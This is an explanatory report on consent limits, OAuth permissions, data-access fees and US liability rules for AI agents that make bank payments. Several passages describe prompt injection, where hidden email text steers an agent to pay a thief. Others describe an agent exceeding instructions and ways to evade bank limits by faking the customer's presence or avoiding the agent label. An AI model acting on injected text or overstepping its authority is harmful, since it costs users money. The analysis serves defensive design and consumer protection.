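India has a similar system for reading financial data. Licensed companies called account aggregators collect the customer's consent and pass the data from the bank to the recipient. Directions from the Reserve Bank of India (2025) require each consent record to include the purpose, the kind of data, the recipients, an expiry date and a web address that receives a notice whenever someone uses the record. The bank must check the record before releasing any data.

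Unaport.ai's *API Version Update* (2025), a developer guide, lists further required fields, including the date range of the data, how often the recipient may fetch it, and how long the recipient may keep it (the "data life"). Under the *Consent Guidelines* from Sahamati, the industry body for account aggregators, the consent screen must explain these terms to the customer.

Sahamati also sets maximum values for each purpose, which Srikanta (2026), in *Fair Use Explained*, describes for companies that the securities regulator oversees:

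| | Budgeting service | Wealth adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Fetches per month | 45 | 31 |
| Bank history | 13 months | 13 months |
| Investment history | 10 years | 20 years |
| Length of consent | 1 year | 1 year |

The budgeting limit allows one refresh a day, plus spare fetches for uneven use, faulty data and long investment histories. Wealth advisers get one fetch for each of the month's 22 trading days and nine more for old records, and may keep the data for a month. Since June 2025 the aggregators have agreed to check each request against these limits as it arrives and block any that exceeds them.

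A company must also get separate consent for each purpose. An assistant with consent for budgeting could point out that a customer's insurance looks expensive, but would need new consent to use the same data to arrange a policy.

The bank can check the dates, but it can't see whether the recipient deletes the data on time. India partly makes up for this by letting only companies supervised by a financial regulator receive data, so an AI company without a licence couldn't receive it directly. The system only lets recipients read data, because aggregators aren't allowed to support transactions.

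By comparison, FDX grants have no date range, and apps can't count on hospitals to support one in SMART scopes.

### How OAuth could express these limits

A bank could add such limits to OAuth without replacing it. In *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell explain that a scope can express a request to read someone's profile but not a request to transfer €45 to a particular shop. Their standard, which the IETF has approved, adds a structured list called `authorization_details` to the app's request.

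Each entry has a `type`, such as a payment or access to account information, which determines what other fields it can contain. The standard suggests some common fields, including `actions` and `datatypes`, and each bank can add its own. The bank must show the customer what the app is requesting and then limit the app to what the customer approves.

The bank must reject a request that contains a field it doesn't recognize, so it can't issue a payment token while ignoring an unfamiliar spending limit. The app can also request a token with less access than the customer approved. For example, an agent approved to read transactions and pay bills could answer a simple question using a token that only lets it list accounts.

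The standard doesn't define a common set of permission types. Zehavi (2026), in *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling*, notes that apps have to learn each bank's types through separate arrangements, and proposes a way to look them up automatically. Until banks agree on the types, an agent company would need to write the same permission differently for each bank.

### A permission to pay the electricity bill

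Suppose Maria tells an agent: "Pay my electricity bill, up to $150 a month, for six months." A bank that supported rich authorization requests could record it like this:

| Field | Value | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| `type` | `recurring_bill_payment` | The permission covers only bill payments |
| `actions` | `initiate`, `status` | The agent can make a payment and check whether it went through |
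| `payerAccount` | Checking account ending 4821 | The agent can't take money from her savings |
| `creditorName` and `creditorAccount` | Her electricity company, with account details from the bank's own list of billers | The agent can't change where the money goes |
| `customerReference` | Maria's customer number at the company | The money goes towards her bill, not someone else's |
| `maxPerMonth` | $150 | The bank refuses anything above this total |
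| `paymentsPerMonth` | 1 | The bank refuses a second payment |
| `validFrom` and `validUntil` | 1 January to 30 June 2027 | The permission ends without Maria having to remember it |

The standard defines `type` and `actions`, and its own payment example includes the creditor fields. The bank would have to define the rest.

The permission stops some mistakes and lets others through:

| What goes wrong | Does the permission stop it? |
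|---|---|
| The agent reads $84.00 as $8,400 | Yes, because the amount is over the limit |
| Hidden text in an email gives a thief's account number | Yes, because the bank uses its own details for the company |
| The agent pays the same $70 bill twice in March | Yes, because only one payment a month is allowed |
| The agent is still running in August | Yes, because the permission has expired |
| The agent pays $140 for a $104 bill | No |
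| The company misreads the meter, and the agent pays the inflated bill | No, if the bill is under $150 |
| The agent pays just before the rent is due, and the rent payment fails | No |
| The agent forgets to pay | No |
| The agent pays with a card saved on the company's website | No, because the bank doesn't check this permission for card payments |

Under this permission, the agent could spend at most $900 over six months, all of it at a company Maria already uses. An overpayment would probably appear as a credit on her next bill, so it would be much easier to fix than a transfer to a thief.

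If the permission ran from 15 January to 14 July but the limit followed calendar months, the total would be $1,050 because the permission would cover parts of seven months. The UK standard reduces the first month's limit in proportion to the days left, which would lower the total to about $982. But it would also cut January's limit to about $82, so the bank might refuse a normal bill. Counting each month from the day Maria approves the permission avoids both problems.

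The limit can also block a payment Maria wants. If her bill reaches $170 in a cold February, the agent has to ask her to approve it separately. She could avoid some of these requests by basing the limit on last winter's highest bill.

### How many requests could agents make?

JPMorgan received 1.89 billion requests from aggregators and other third parties in June 2025, and customers initiated only 13% of them, according to Advisor Perspectives' *In JPMorgan's Data Deal With Plaid, the Giants Cement Their Position* (2025). Software made the rest without a customer asking at the time. A JPMorgan employee wrote in a July memo that the requests were "massively taxing our systems".

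JPMorgan was preparing to charge for access when it produced these figures, and it hasn't shown how close its systems were to their limits. The growth in requests may also come mostly from an increase in the number of apps. JPMorgan's Kate Prochaska told a panel that monthly requests had doubled from one billion in 2023 to two billion, while the number of apps had risen from 5,000 to 11,000, Payments Dive reported. On those figures, the average app made about 182,000 requests a month, down from 200,000.

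Agents could push the total up quickly. The table shows what happens if each request covers one account:

| How often the agent checks | Requests per account per day | Requests per day for a million users | Requests in 30 days for a million users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 times a month, India's budgeting limit | 1.5 | 1.5 million | 45 million |
| Four times a day, the EU's background limit | 4 | 4 million | 120 million |
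| Hourly | 24 | 24 million | 720 million |

A million users whose agents each made one request an hour would generate 38% as many requests in a month as JPMorgan received from all third parties in June 2025. About 2.6 million such users would match that total. If each user had three accounts and the agent requested balances and transactions separately every hour, it would make 144 requests per user per day.

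Few tasks need hourly checks, though an agent that warns a customer before an overdraft may have good reason to check the balance often. Banks could reduce the number of requests by notifying the agent when the balance falls below a certain amount.

### What the EU and US rules allow

In the EU, a licensed company can read account data whenever the customer actively requests it. Background access, meaning access without such a request, is limited to four times in 24 hours unless the company and the bank agree on more with the customer's consent. The FCA, the UK's financial regulator, sets the same limit and also requires the customer to have confirmed background access.

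Companies have asked the European Banking Authority (EBA) whether opening an app counts as an active request or the customer has to press a refresh button. Agents make this question harder. A customer who asks an assistant whether they can afford a sofa is probably requesting the data, but a customer whose agent checks the balance at 3 a.m. because of last week's instruction probably isn't, so the request limit would apply.

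Banks may have to rely on the agent company to tell them whether the customer is present. Rowe explains in *Allowed frequency of AIS consent requests* that the bank Triodos treats a request as unattended if it doesn't include the customer's internet address. An agent company could get around the limit on unattended requests by adding the address when the customer wasn't there.

The blocked American rule sets no fixed number of requests. CFPB's *§ 1033.311 Requirements applicable to developer interface* says a bank must not unreasonably restrict how often an authorized company requests data. Any restriction has to be non-discriminatory and follow the bank's written policies, and matching an industry standard counts as evidence that it is reasonable. A bank that allowed every app four background requests a day would have a much better defence than one that allowed agents four and budgeting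 apps 24.

The Consumer Bankers Association (2024) asked the bureau to explain what would make a limit "unreasonable" and to let banks charge reasonable fees. The first request is fair because neither a bank nor an agent company can plan around a term that a court might define years later.

### What JPMorgan's fees do to agents

While the rule is blocked, contracts largely determine how often companies can request data and what they pay. In July 2025, JPMorgan sent aggregators price lists that would have cost the industry hundreds of millions of dollars, with higher charges for companies focused on payments, according to Bloomberg's *JPMorgan Tells Fintechs to Pay Up for Customer Data Access* (2025). Plaid agreed to pay in September. By November, JPMorgan also had contracts with Yodlee, Morningstar and Akoya, and the four companies accounted for more than 95% of third-party requests, Payment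 Expert reported. JPMorgan accepted lower prices than it first proposed and made concessions on how it would handle the aggregators' requests.

The terms of Plaid's deal with JPMorganChase are secret, but people familiar with it put the fees at fractions of a cent per data pull, according to American Banker's *JPMorganChase reaches deal to charge Plaid for customer data*. EMARKETER's *How JPMorgan's 'open banking' fees are playing out* mentions CNBC's speculation that Plaid could pay up to $300 million a year. That would be about 1.3 cents per request even if Plaid had made every third-party request at June 2025 volume, so the estimate is too high to fit the reported fees.

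JPMorgan charges for each request, so the bill depends on how often an agent checks an account. At a hypothetical fee of a tenth of a cent, an agent that checked one account hourly would cost $8.76 a year, while one that checked daily would cost 37 cents. For a million users, the difference would be about $8.4 million a year. A company offering a free assistant therefore has a good reason to stop it from checking accounts unnecessarily.

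Prochaska said that companies became "more judicious" after JPMorgan announced that it would charge. PNC's head of retail banking, Alex Overstrom, argued that free, unlimited access gives companies little reason to limit how often they collect data. But Plaid said it wouldn't pass the new fees on to its clients, so the fees may give only Plaid, and not the company that designs the agent, an incentive to reduce requests.

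Fees can also lead to worse service. To avoid them, an agent company might rely on yesterday's balance, and the agent might then make a payment that overdraws the account. Higher charges for payment uses would make this worse, because payments most need current data. If agent companies pay the fees, customers may pay more too, a concern Lacey Aaker of Consumer Reports raised about data fee deals in Bloomberg's *JPMorgan-Plaid Data Fee Deal Shifts Open Banking Battlefield*.

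### Would narrower permissions wear customers out?

Narrow permissions mean more consent screens, and people often don't read them. In *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012) found that only 17% of participants paid attention to permissions when installing phone apps, both in a survey of 308 people and in a lab study of 25. Only 3% of the survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what the permissions meant. The study is old and didn't involve money, but it is a good reason not to rely on customers to catch a badly drafted permission.

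The burden of narrow permissions depends on the alternative. Someone with 20 monthly bills who gave the agent a separate six-month permission for each would approve 40 permissions a year, compared with 240 approvals if they reviewed every payment. A single broad permission would take one approval, but a mistake could cost far more.

In the UK, Open Banking Limited's *VRP Payments with delegated SCA* (2026) describes payments that the customer authenticates one by one, which allows looser limits on the overall permission. Authenticating each payment makes sense for occasional large purchases but not for 20 routine bills. For those, the bank could list all the payees and limits on one screen and ask for approval again only when something changed.

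### Could banks use limits against competitors?

A bank that wanted to keep customers from moving their deposits could slow down outside agents and blame the load on its servers. Fintech groups already suspect banks of using fees this way. When Plaid agreed to pay JPMorgan, Steve Boms, who leads one of the groups, accused large data providers of imposing "unlawful tolls on consumers and competition", Banking Dive reported.

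Answering data requests costs banks money, and an agent that requests the same data every minute wastes money, whoever built it. Outsiders could more easily tell a genuine limit from a pretext if banks published their limits, explained the load that justified them and applied them to their own assistants. If JPMorgan's assistant could check a balance every five minutes while ChatGPT could check it only once a day, server load would be a poor explanation for the difference.

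Hospitals already face a similar test. They may restrict an app that slows their systems, but they must treat other apps the same way.

### Is "agent" the right category?

The big American banks' October policies distinguish agents from other apps. This is simple to explain, and there is a reasonable argument for it, because hostile text can steer an agent but not a conventional bill-payment app.

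The label "agent" is a poor guide to how much risk or server load an app creates. A conventional app that can make payments puts more of a customer's money at risk than an agent that can only read data. An ordinary script that checks for updates every minute puts the same load on a server as an agent that does so.

Companies could also avoid the "agent" label. A language model could choose which bills to pay and pass the list to ordinary code, which would send the requests. Whether that counts as an agent is debatable, and the bank would see only the requests from the code. If products labeled as agents got worse terms, companies that were honest about using them would be at a disadvantage to those that didn't disclose it.

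A bank could avoid these problems by setting the same limits for every program according to the action:

- Reading data that the customer has just asked for needs no daily limit, as long as the requests don't overload the server.
- Background reading could start at four times a day, with more for tasks such as overdraft warnings.
- Payments without individual approval should have a fixed payee, a monthly maximum and an expiry date.

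In practice, these rules would restrict agents more than conventional apps, because agents are more likely to try something the rules don't allow. They would also protect customers from faulty conventional apps.

Stricter limits on agents could still be justified if the evidence supported them. If agents made twice as many wrong payments as conventional apps with the same permissions, a bank could fairly give them a lower monthly maximum or a shorter expiry. The bank would need to compare the two first, and relax the limits if agents improved.

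## Who bears the loss in the United States when an agent makes a payment the consumer did not want?

A consumer who gives an AI agent her bank login will usually bear the loss if the agent pays the wrong amount. If a thief steals that login from the agent's company, the bank will usually have to refund most of the money. American law hasn't settled who bears the loss when hidden text tricks the agent into making a payment.

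The rules depend on the type of payment. Regulation E covers most electronic payments from a consumer's bank account, including ACH payments, debit cards and apps such as Zelle. Regulation Z covers credit cards, and state law covers most wire transfers.

### How Regulation E decides whether a payment was authorized

Regulation E carries out the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978. A bank has to absorb most of the loss from an unauthorized transfer and none of the loss from an authorized one. Four questions decide which kind it is:

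1. Did someone other than the consumer start the transfer? If the consumer started it herself, it generally counts as authorized, even if a scammer lied to her about where the money was going.
2. Did that person have actual authority? This means the consumer's real permission, not just the appearance of it.
3. Did the consumer benefit from the transfer? If she did, it doesn't count as unauthorized.
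4. Did the consumer furnish that person with an "access device", meaning a card, code or other means of access to the account? If she did, she bears the loss until she tells the bank that the person may no longer make transfers.

The fourth question matters most for agents that log in with a password. The regulation's official commentary covers a consumer who gives an access device to someone, such as a relative or co-worker, and lets them make transfers. If that person "exceeds the authority given, the consumer is fully liable for the transfers" unless she has already told the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. For example, a mother who lends her son a debit card to withdraw $50 bears the loss if he withdraws $500.

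According to the law firm Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, the law presumes that a consumer who gives an AI agent her credentials has authorized its payments, even those she did not intend. Goodwin considers the division of losses between customers and banks largely settled. That is fair for an agent's own mistakes but too confident for payments that a criminal causes.

Under the commentary, a transfer is unauthorized if the person making it obtained the access device by fraud or robbery. In 2021 guidance, the consumer bureau applied this to a caller who pretends to be from the bank and talks a customer into revealing a password or a one-time code. The bank must treat the thief's transfers as unauthorized even though the customer handed over the information.

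### How much the consumer can lose

Even when a transfer is unauthorized, the consumer may have to pay part of the loss. eCFR's *Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers*, the government's online text of the rule, sets three levels for a lost or stolen access device:

- If she tells the bank within two business days of learning about the loss or theft, she owes at most $50.
- If she takes longer, she owes at most $500.
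- If she doesn't report an unauthorized transfer within 60 days after the bank sends the statement showing it, she may also owe the full amount of later transfers, with no upper limit.

For the two higher levels, the bank must show that earlier notice would have prevented the later transfers.

Suppose a thief steals Maria's bank password from the company that runs her agent. The sums below follow an example in *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act* (Benton, 2025), by a specialist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia.

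| Date in 2027 | What happens | What Maria owes |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 4 January | The company tells Maria about the theft | |
| Tuesday 5 January | The thief takes $100 | $50 |
| Friday 8 January | The thief takes $600 | $450, which brings her to the $500 limit |
| Friday 29 January | The bank sends a statement showing both transfers | |
| Monday 5 April | The thief takes $400, more than 60 days after the statement | $400 |
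| Tuesday 6 April | Maria tells the bank | |

Maria owes $900 of the $1,100. If she had called the bank by the end of Wednesday 6 January, she would have owed no more than $50.

Her loss would also be smaller if the thief had used only her account and routing numbers in an ACH debit. The $50 and $500 levels don't apply when a transfer involves no access device, so she would owe nothing for the first two transfers and $400 for the last.

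Even if Maria was careless, the bank can't increase these amounts. Benton notes that even writing a PIN on a debit card doesn't raise a customer's liability. Choosing an unreliable agent company shouldn't raise it either.

### Who has to prove what, and how quickly

If the dispute goes to court, the Act requires the bank to prove either that the transfer was authorized or that the consumer meets the conditions for sharing the loss. That burden matters because banks complain that they can't tell a customer's own agent from a thief's. A login record proves only that someone used the right password. If the bank can't show that Maria gave the password to whoever made the payment, the bank should lose.

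Before any lawsuit, the bank has to investigate:

1. Maria has 60 days from the date the bank sends the statement to report an error.
2. The bank has 10 business days to investigate. It can take up to 45 days if it credits her account in the meantime, although it may hold back up to $50. For some transfers, including most debit card purchases, the limit is 90 days.
3. The bank must report its findings within three business days of finishing and correct any error within one business day of finding it.
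4. If it rejects her claim, it must explain why in writing and give her copies of the documents it relied on if she asks.

The best evidence about an agent's payment is often the agent company's log of what the software read and did. Regulation E gives the bank no quick way to get that log from a company it has no contract with. Maria may be able to get it herself, so she should save the conversation before disconnecting the agent.

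### What happens if the agent gets a $120 electricity bill wrong?

Suppose Maria tells her agent, "Pay the $120 electricity bill." The agent has her checking account password, except in the cases involving a token or a credit card.

| What happens | Likely result | How certain |
|---|---|---|
| The agent sends the electricity company $1,200 | The bank owes Maria nothing, but she can ask the electricity company for the extra $1,080 | Very likely |
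| Hidden text in an email makes the agent send $120 to a thief | Maria probably bears the loss | Unsettled, with good arguments on both sides |
| A thief steals the agent's payment token and sends himself money | The bank refunds all of it, or all but $50, if Maria reports it promptly | Likely |
| The agent pays after Maria has told the bank to cut it off | The bank refunds a payment that went to a stranger, but probably not one that paid her own bill | Likely |
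| The agent charges $1,200 to her credit card | Maria can't treat the charge as unauthorized and has to ask the electricity company for a refund | Likely |

In the $1,200 case, Maria gave the agent access and it exceeded her instructions. She also received a benefit, because the extra money should appear as a credit on her electricity account. Regulation E requires banks to correct "incorrect" transfers as well as unauthorized ones, but the bank sent exactly the amount it was instructed to send. If the payment overdrew her account, she would have to seek reimbursement of the overdraft fee from the agent's company.

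The result would be different if the agent had approved $120 and the electricity company had collected $1,200. Nobody acting for Maria would have agreed to the larger amount, so she would have a good claim against the bank for the difference.

In the token case, Maria gave the thief nothing. Her permission covered the agent's company, and the company's poor security doesn't extend that permission to the thief. The bank may see the same token it saw in last month's legitimate payments, but it still has to prove that the new payment was authorized.

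In the cut-off case, Maria has to tell the bank that she has cut off the agent. Disconnecting it in its app doesn't count as telling the bank, and the agent's company may still have her password. Regulation E accepts notice by phone for lost or stolen access devices, and the notice counts once the consumer has done what is reasonably necessary to inform the bank, even if the message never reaches the right employee. A court would have little reason to require more than that when a consumer cuts off an agent.

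Even after that call, the bank may not owe her the $120 if the agent used it to pay her real electricity bill. She owed that money anyway, so she benefited from the transfer. The call protects her much better against payments to strangers.

### Why a credit card gives different answers

Under Regulation Z, a cardholder owes at most $50 for unauthorized use of a credit card. But use is unauthorized only if the person using the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority, and the cardholder received no benefit. Apparent authority exists when the cardholder's conduct would lead a merchant to reasonably believe the person may use the card.

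This standard can make cardholders responsible for much more than they agreed to. In *Martin v. American Express*, decided by an Alabama appeals court in 1978, Martin lent his card to a business associate and told him to charge no more than $500. The associate charged about $5,300. The court held that Martin had authorized the use and owed the money, even though he had asked American Express to limit the account's total charges to $1,000. In *Towers World Airways v. PHH Aviation Systems* (1991), a federal appeals court in New York similarly held a company responsible for about $89,000 of fuel that a pilot bought against instructions.

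An agent with Maria's card number resembles the business associate. The electricity company has no way to know that she wanted to pay only $120, so the agent probably has apparent authority. A cardholder agreement may also make her responsible. For example, a Citibank store-card agreement makes the cardholder responsible for transactions by people she allows to use the account, "even if you did not intend to be responsible".

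A thief who uses hidden text to obtain a card payment can't claim he reasonably believed that the agent had authority, because he knows Maria never meant to pay him. If he posed as a shop, Maria can also dispute the charge whether or not the agent had authority, because Regulation Z lets a cardholder dispute a charge for goods or services that she didn't accept or that the seller didn't deliver as agreed.

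The cardholder must send the dispute in writing within 60 days after the issuer sends the first statement showing the charge. The issuer then has two billing cycles, and no more than 90 days, to resolve it. Meanwhile, she can withhold the disputed amount, which is an advantage over having to recover money that has already left a checking account.

The dispute over goods doesn't cover every disappointing purchase. If an agent orders blue curtains as instructed and Maria then decides she dislikes blue, the seller has delivered what the agent ordered. Goodwin warns merchants that consumers may describe simple regret as a failure of delivery or acceptance.

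Merchants often bear the loss when a cardholder wins a dispute. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025), the card issuer generally reimburses the cardholder first and can pass the loss to the merchant through a chargeback, unless the merchant has enough evidence that the transaction was properly authorized. The law firm asks how a merchant can produce that evidence when an AI agent made the payment. A signed mandate, which records the purchase the consumer approved, could help, but it wouldn't prove that the agent understood her.

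The card networks also promise cardholders "zero liability" for unauthorized transactions, subject to conditions. The promise removes the $50 a cardholder could otherwise owe and can apply to debit cards too. It doesn't cover an agent's overspending if the payment counts as authorized.

### Is software a "person"?

Regulation E's commentary on exceeding authority concerns a "person" who has the consumer's access device. The regulation defines a person as a human being or an organization, so an AI agent almost certainly doesn't qualify. The Ninth Circuit likewise called Perplexity's shopping assistant a tool in the Amazon case, although the court was interpreting a different statute.

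A bank can still deny Maria's claim over the $1,200 payment, leaving her with the loss, on either of two arguments. It can argue that she started the transfer herself, using the agent as a tool, just as if she had typed an extra zero. Or it can argue that the agent's company started it, using the password she had given it.

The choice matters more when an attacker takes control of the agent. If the agent is only a tool, the attacker may be the one who started the transfer. He had no authority, Maria received no benefit, and she never gave him an access device. If the agent's company started the transfer, the bank can rely on the rule that makes Maria responsible for transfers by people she gives access to.

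### Does a token count as an access device?

A username and password clearly count as an access device. Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (2026), in the version that took effect in May, lists them in its definition. It is less clear whether an OAuth token counts, because an access device must be something the consumer can use to start transfers. A token is usually stored on the agent company's servers, where the consumer never sees it and couldn't use it.

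A narrow reading of "access device" would help consumers, because the rule about furnished access applies only if Maria furnished one. If a payment token isn't an access device, an agent company that used its token to send a stranger $1,200 instead of $120 would have made a transfer without actual authority, and the bank might have to refund it. If the company made the same mistake using a password Maria had shared, she would bear the loss.

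Banks would reply that a token is an "other means of access" and that Maria furnished it by logging in and approving the connection. That argument has force, since she did choose to let the company make payments. But the token would then also be an access device when a thief steals it, and the bank could charge Maria part of the loss only if it were an *accepted* access device. Benton explains that a consumer accepts a device by, for example, requesting and receiving it, or using it to transfer money. Maria has done neither with the token, which is a string of characters stored on another company's server.

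A read-only token can't start a transfer, so the question of who bears the loss doesn't arise. But if the agent reads the consumer's account number and someone uses it in an ACH debit, the rules for transfers without an access device would probably apply.

### Is being tricked through an agent like being tricked yourself?

Courts distinguish between a thief who uses a customer's access and a customer who sends the money herself. In *Ognibene v. Citibank*, a 1981 New York case, a stranger at a cash machine watched a customer type his code, borrowed the customer's card on the pretense of testing a faulty machine, and took $400. The court held that the customer hadn't furnished the access device, because he had never given the thief the code.

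A customer who makes the transfer usually bears the loss. In *Wilkins v. Navy Federal Credit Union* (2023), a federal judge in New Jersey rejected a claim over Zelle payments that a customer had sent to scammers, because the customer had started the transfers and so they weren't unauthorized.

A prompt-injection payment falls between these cases. The thief never has Maria's password, and Maria never decides to pay the thief. Three comparisons are available:

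- **A tricked assistant.** If Maria's son had her card and paid a fake bill, she would probably bear the loss, because she gave him access and he misused it by mistake.
- **A tricked customer.** If the agent's actions count as Maria's own, the payment resembles the Zelle transfers, and she bears the loss.
- **Malicious software.** If a criminal infected her laptop and sent a payment while she was logged in, the criminal would have started the transfer, and the bank would have to refund it.

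Maria's best argument is that hidden text is much like malicious software because it makes her agent follow a stranger's instructions. The bank's best reply is that she gave the power to send money to a program that can act on what it reads, and the program read something false without anyone breaking into anything. The commentary on exceeded authority helps the bank, so Maria is more likely to lose. She would have a better chance if she could show that the text took over the agent completely, rather than misleading it about an account number.

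### When does the agent's company take on a bank's duties?

Under Regulation E's service-provider rule, a company that doesn't hold the consumer's account still has most of a bank's duties if it provides electronic transfers to consumers, issues an access device that they can use to reach their account, and has no agreement with the account-holding bank about that access. These duties include investigating errors and limiting the consumer's liability. The account-holding bank then has far fewer duties for those transfers, but it must still show them on statements and help investigate errors.

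An old example in the official commentary fits some agents well. In it, a company issues a consumer a code for ordering transfers by telephone and carries out the transfers through the ACH network. The rule can apply because membership of that network doesn't by itself count as an agreement between the company and the consumer's bank.

A company that gives consumers a login to an AI assistant instead of a telephone code could be a service provider if it offers bill payment and collects the money by ACH. A company whose assistant only reads accounts is not a service provider, and one whose assistant prepares a payment for the consumer to approve at her own bank probably is not either.

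An aggregator such as Plaid may fall outside the rule if its contract with the bank covers payments. But Regulation E also treats a company as a "financial institution" if it issues an access device and agrees with a consumer to provide electronic transfers. An agent company or aggregator that did both could have its own duties under Regulation E, whatever contracts it had with banks.

This could reverse the result in the $1,200 case. A financial institution must transfer the correct amount when its customer properly instructs it. If the agent's company counts as Maria's financial institution for bill payments, it breached that duty by sending $1,200 when she told it to send $120. She could then demand a correction under the Act's deadlines instead of relying on the company's terms of service.

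Companies usually promise little in those terms. OpenAI's terms of December 2024, for instance, capped its liability to US users at $100 or the previous year's fees, whichever was higher. If the company had duties under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, a cap like that couldn't override the consumer's rights under the Act. If it had no such duties, Maria would have to rely on ordinary contract and agency law.

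Goodwin sees the greatest legal risk in these disputes between users and agent companies. The outcome depends on what the user said, what the agent understood and what records exist. In Goodwin's example, an agent books a flight with a one-hour connection, during which the passenger must clear customs and recheck bags. The ticket meets every condition the user stated, but the user could argue that they obviously also needed to be able to catch the second flight.

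The user would have a stronger case against the company that provides the AI agent if that company were her legal agent, because it would then owe her a duty of reasonable care. According to Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code*, that legal relationship is possible. A court would look at what the company promised and how it behaved, so it could reach different conclusions about two products that run the same language model.

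### Is the consumer bound by what the agent buys?

The bank's duty to refund a payment is separate from any contract the consumer has with the seller. Every state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model law that recognizes contracts made by "electronic agents", which are programs that act without a person reviewing each step. If Maria's agent orders a heater, she can owe the seller the price even if she never saw the order.

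According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout*, UETA also lets a person avoid a transaction if she had no opportunity to prevent or correct an error, even her own. She must also notify the other side promptly, return what she received and not have benefited from it.

The statute's wording limits its usefulness for AI agents, because it covers an error that an individual makes while dealing with *another person's* electronic agent, such as typing 10 instead of 1 on a website with no confirmation page. If Maria asks for one heater and her own agent orders ten, she has to persuade a court that the agent's mistake counts as hers. A seller that showed the agent a confirmation page could also argue that it gave Maria an opportunity to correct the order, even though she never saw the page.

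### What the banks changed in November 2026

Several banks now state their position on agents in their terms. Citi (2026) added a section on third-party AI agents to its online user agreement in November. If a customer gives an agent her login, Citi will treat everything the agent does as authorized by her. She is responsible if the agent misinterprets her instructions, takes unintended actions or exceeds its authority, "except as otherwise permitted under applicable law". The section does not apply to Citi's own AI tools.

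Wells Fargo's new terms took effect on 24 November. In its summary, *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026), the bank tells customers that it may treat requests from an AI tool "as if they came directly from you". Faisal's *Wells Fargo's New Rule* (2026) quotes the agreement itself, which treats an agent's instructions as "initiated and authorized directly by you" and says that customers use agents "AT YOUR OWN RISK". The bank doesn't monitor agents' activities, even when manipulated inputs such as prompt injection steer them.

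PNC and Citizens also changed their terms on agents, according to *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다* (송, 2026), an article on the Korean news site Wikitree. *AI Agent Liability* (Inteligencia, 2026), a consultant's blog post, likewise reports that Citi, PNC and Citizens hold customers liable for what agents do with their accounts.

The Korea Daily's *AI Banking Liability* (2026) reports that Bank of America has warned customers not to give AI systems their login details. It also quotes PNC's chief executive, Bill Demchak, who argues that AI developers must bear responsibility when transactions go wrong. He has a point, because the developer chooses the model, safeguards and payment tools, and neither the bank nor the customer can inspect them.

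### Can a bank's terms override Regulation E?

A contract can't make a consumer owe more for an unauthorized transfer than Regulation E allows. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act also voids any agreement that waives a consumer's rights under it. According to the consumer bureau's 2021 guidance, a bank deciding whether a transfer was unauthorized can't rely on a term that removes Regulation E protection from customers who have shared account information with a third party.

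This doesn't make all of the new terms invalid. Regulation E itself puts the loss on Maria when someone she gave access to makes a transfer, so a bank that repeats the rule takes nothing away from her. The trouble starts where a term goes further:

| Bank's term | What Regulation E or the Act provides | Is the term likely to hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Citi treats whatever the agent does as authorized | The consumer is responsible for someone to whom she furnished access, until she tells the bank to stop | Mostly, for an agent's mistakes before she gives notice |
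| Citi also treats use of her login by anyone who gets it through a leak as authorized | A thief who steals an access device makes unauthorized transfers, and carelessness doesn't raise her liability | No, if the leak was a theft |
| Citi has no obligation to investigate whether the agent's actions were valid | The bank must investigate when she reports an error on time | No, once she reports one |
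| Citi's records are conclusive unless there is "substantial evidence to the contrary" | The bank has the burden of proof | Probably not in a dispute over an unauthorized transfer |
| Wells Fargo customers must keep proof that they revoked an agent's access | A phone call can be enough, and the bank has the burden of proof | The bank can ask for proof, but a missing record shouldn't decide the case by itself |

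The term on leaked logins is the most serious problem. If criminals broke into an AI company's servers and stole 10,000 Citi passwords, Citi's wording would treat every affected customer as having authorized the criminals' transfers. The phrase about applicable law appears only in the sentence on the agent's errors and excess authority, so it doesn't limit the sentence on leaks. A court could strike out the sentence on leaks without voiding the rest of the agreement, because Citi included a clause that keeps the remaining terms valid.

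Wells Fargo's wording is safer. Its liability terms apply "subject to applicable law or regulation", Faisal reports, so Regulation E should prevail wherever they conflict. But few customers will know which losses that phrase covers. A customer who reads that she uses agents at her own risk may assume that stolen money is gone and let the 60-day deadline pass without reporting the theft.

Citi and Wells Fargo also define agents broadly, including software that takes "non-autonomous" action for a customer. A script that pays the same bill every month could fall under the new terms even if it contains no language model.

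Customers may find it hard to test any of this in court. The May version of the Wells Fargo agreement requires binding arbitration for most disputes and waives class actions. The Act protects a consumer's right to bring a claim, but a federal appeals court held in *Johnson v. West Suburban Bank* (2000) that such claims can go to arbitration. Arbitrators could decide many agent cases without producing a ruling that binds other banks.

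### Payments that Regulation E doesn't cover

Business accounts fall outside Regulation E, so a shop owner whose agent overpays a supplier depends mainly on her contract with the bank and on state law. Faisal notes that Wells Fargo's terms make this explicit.

Most wire transfers are also excluded and fall under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which every state has adopted. The bank and customer agree on a security procedure, such as a one-time code. If the procedure is commercially reasonable and the bank follows it in good faith, the customer is generally bound by the payment, even if she didn't authorize it. An agent with access to her email or text messages might be able to read the code, and so might a thief who controls the agent. Consumers should therefore be especially reluctant to let an agent send wires.

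New York's attorney general, Letitia James, sued Citibank in 2024 after thieves broke into customers' online accounts and wired money out. Citibank responded, Newsday reported, that the Uniform Commercial Code governs these transfers, not the Electronic Fund Transfer Act. In January 2025 a federal judge in Manhattan let the claim under the Act go ahead, reasoning that the Act's exclusion for wire transfers covers the wire between banks but not the customer's electronic instruction to her own bank. If that reading prevails, Regulation E's limits on consumer liability would also protect a customer when a thief uses a stolen agent login to wire money out of her account.

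### What regulators and lawmakers have done

PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks' Agentic AI Policies* (7 December 2026) reported that regulators were examining whether banks' liability policies on AI agents are unfair to customers. Federal law prohibits unfair and deceptive practices by banks, so regulators could act against a misleading term before a customer loses money and sues.

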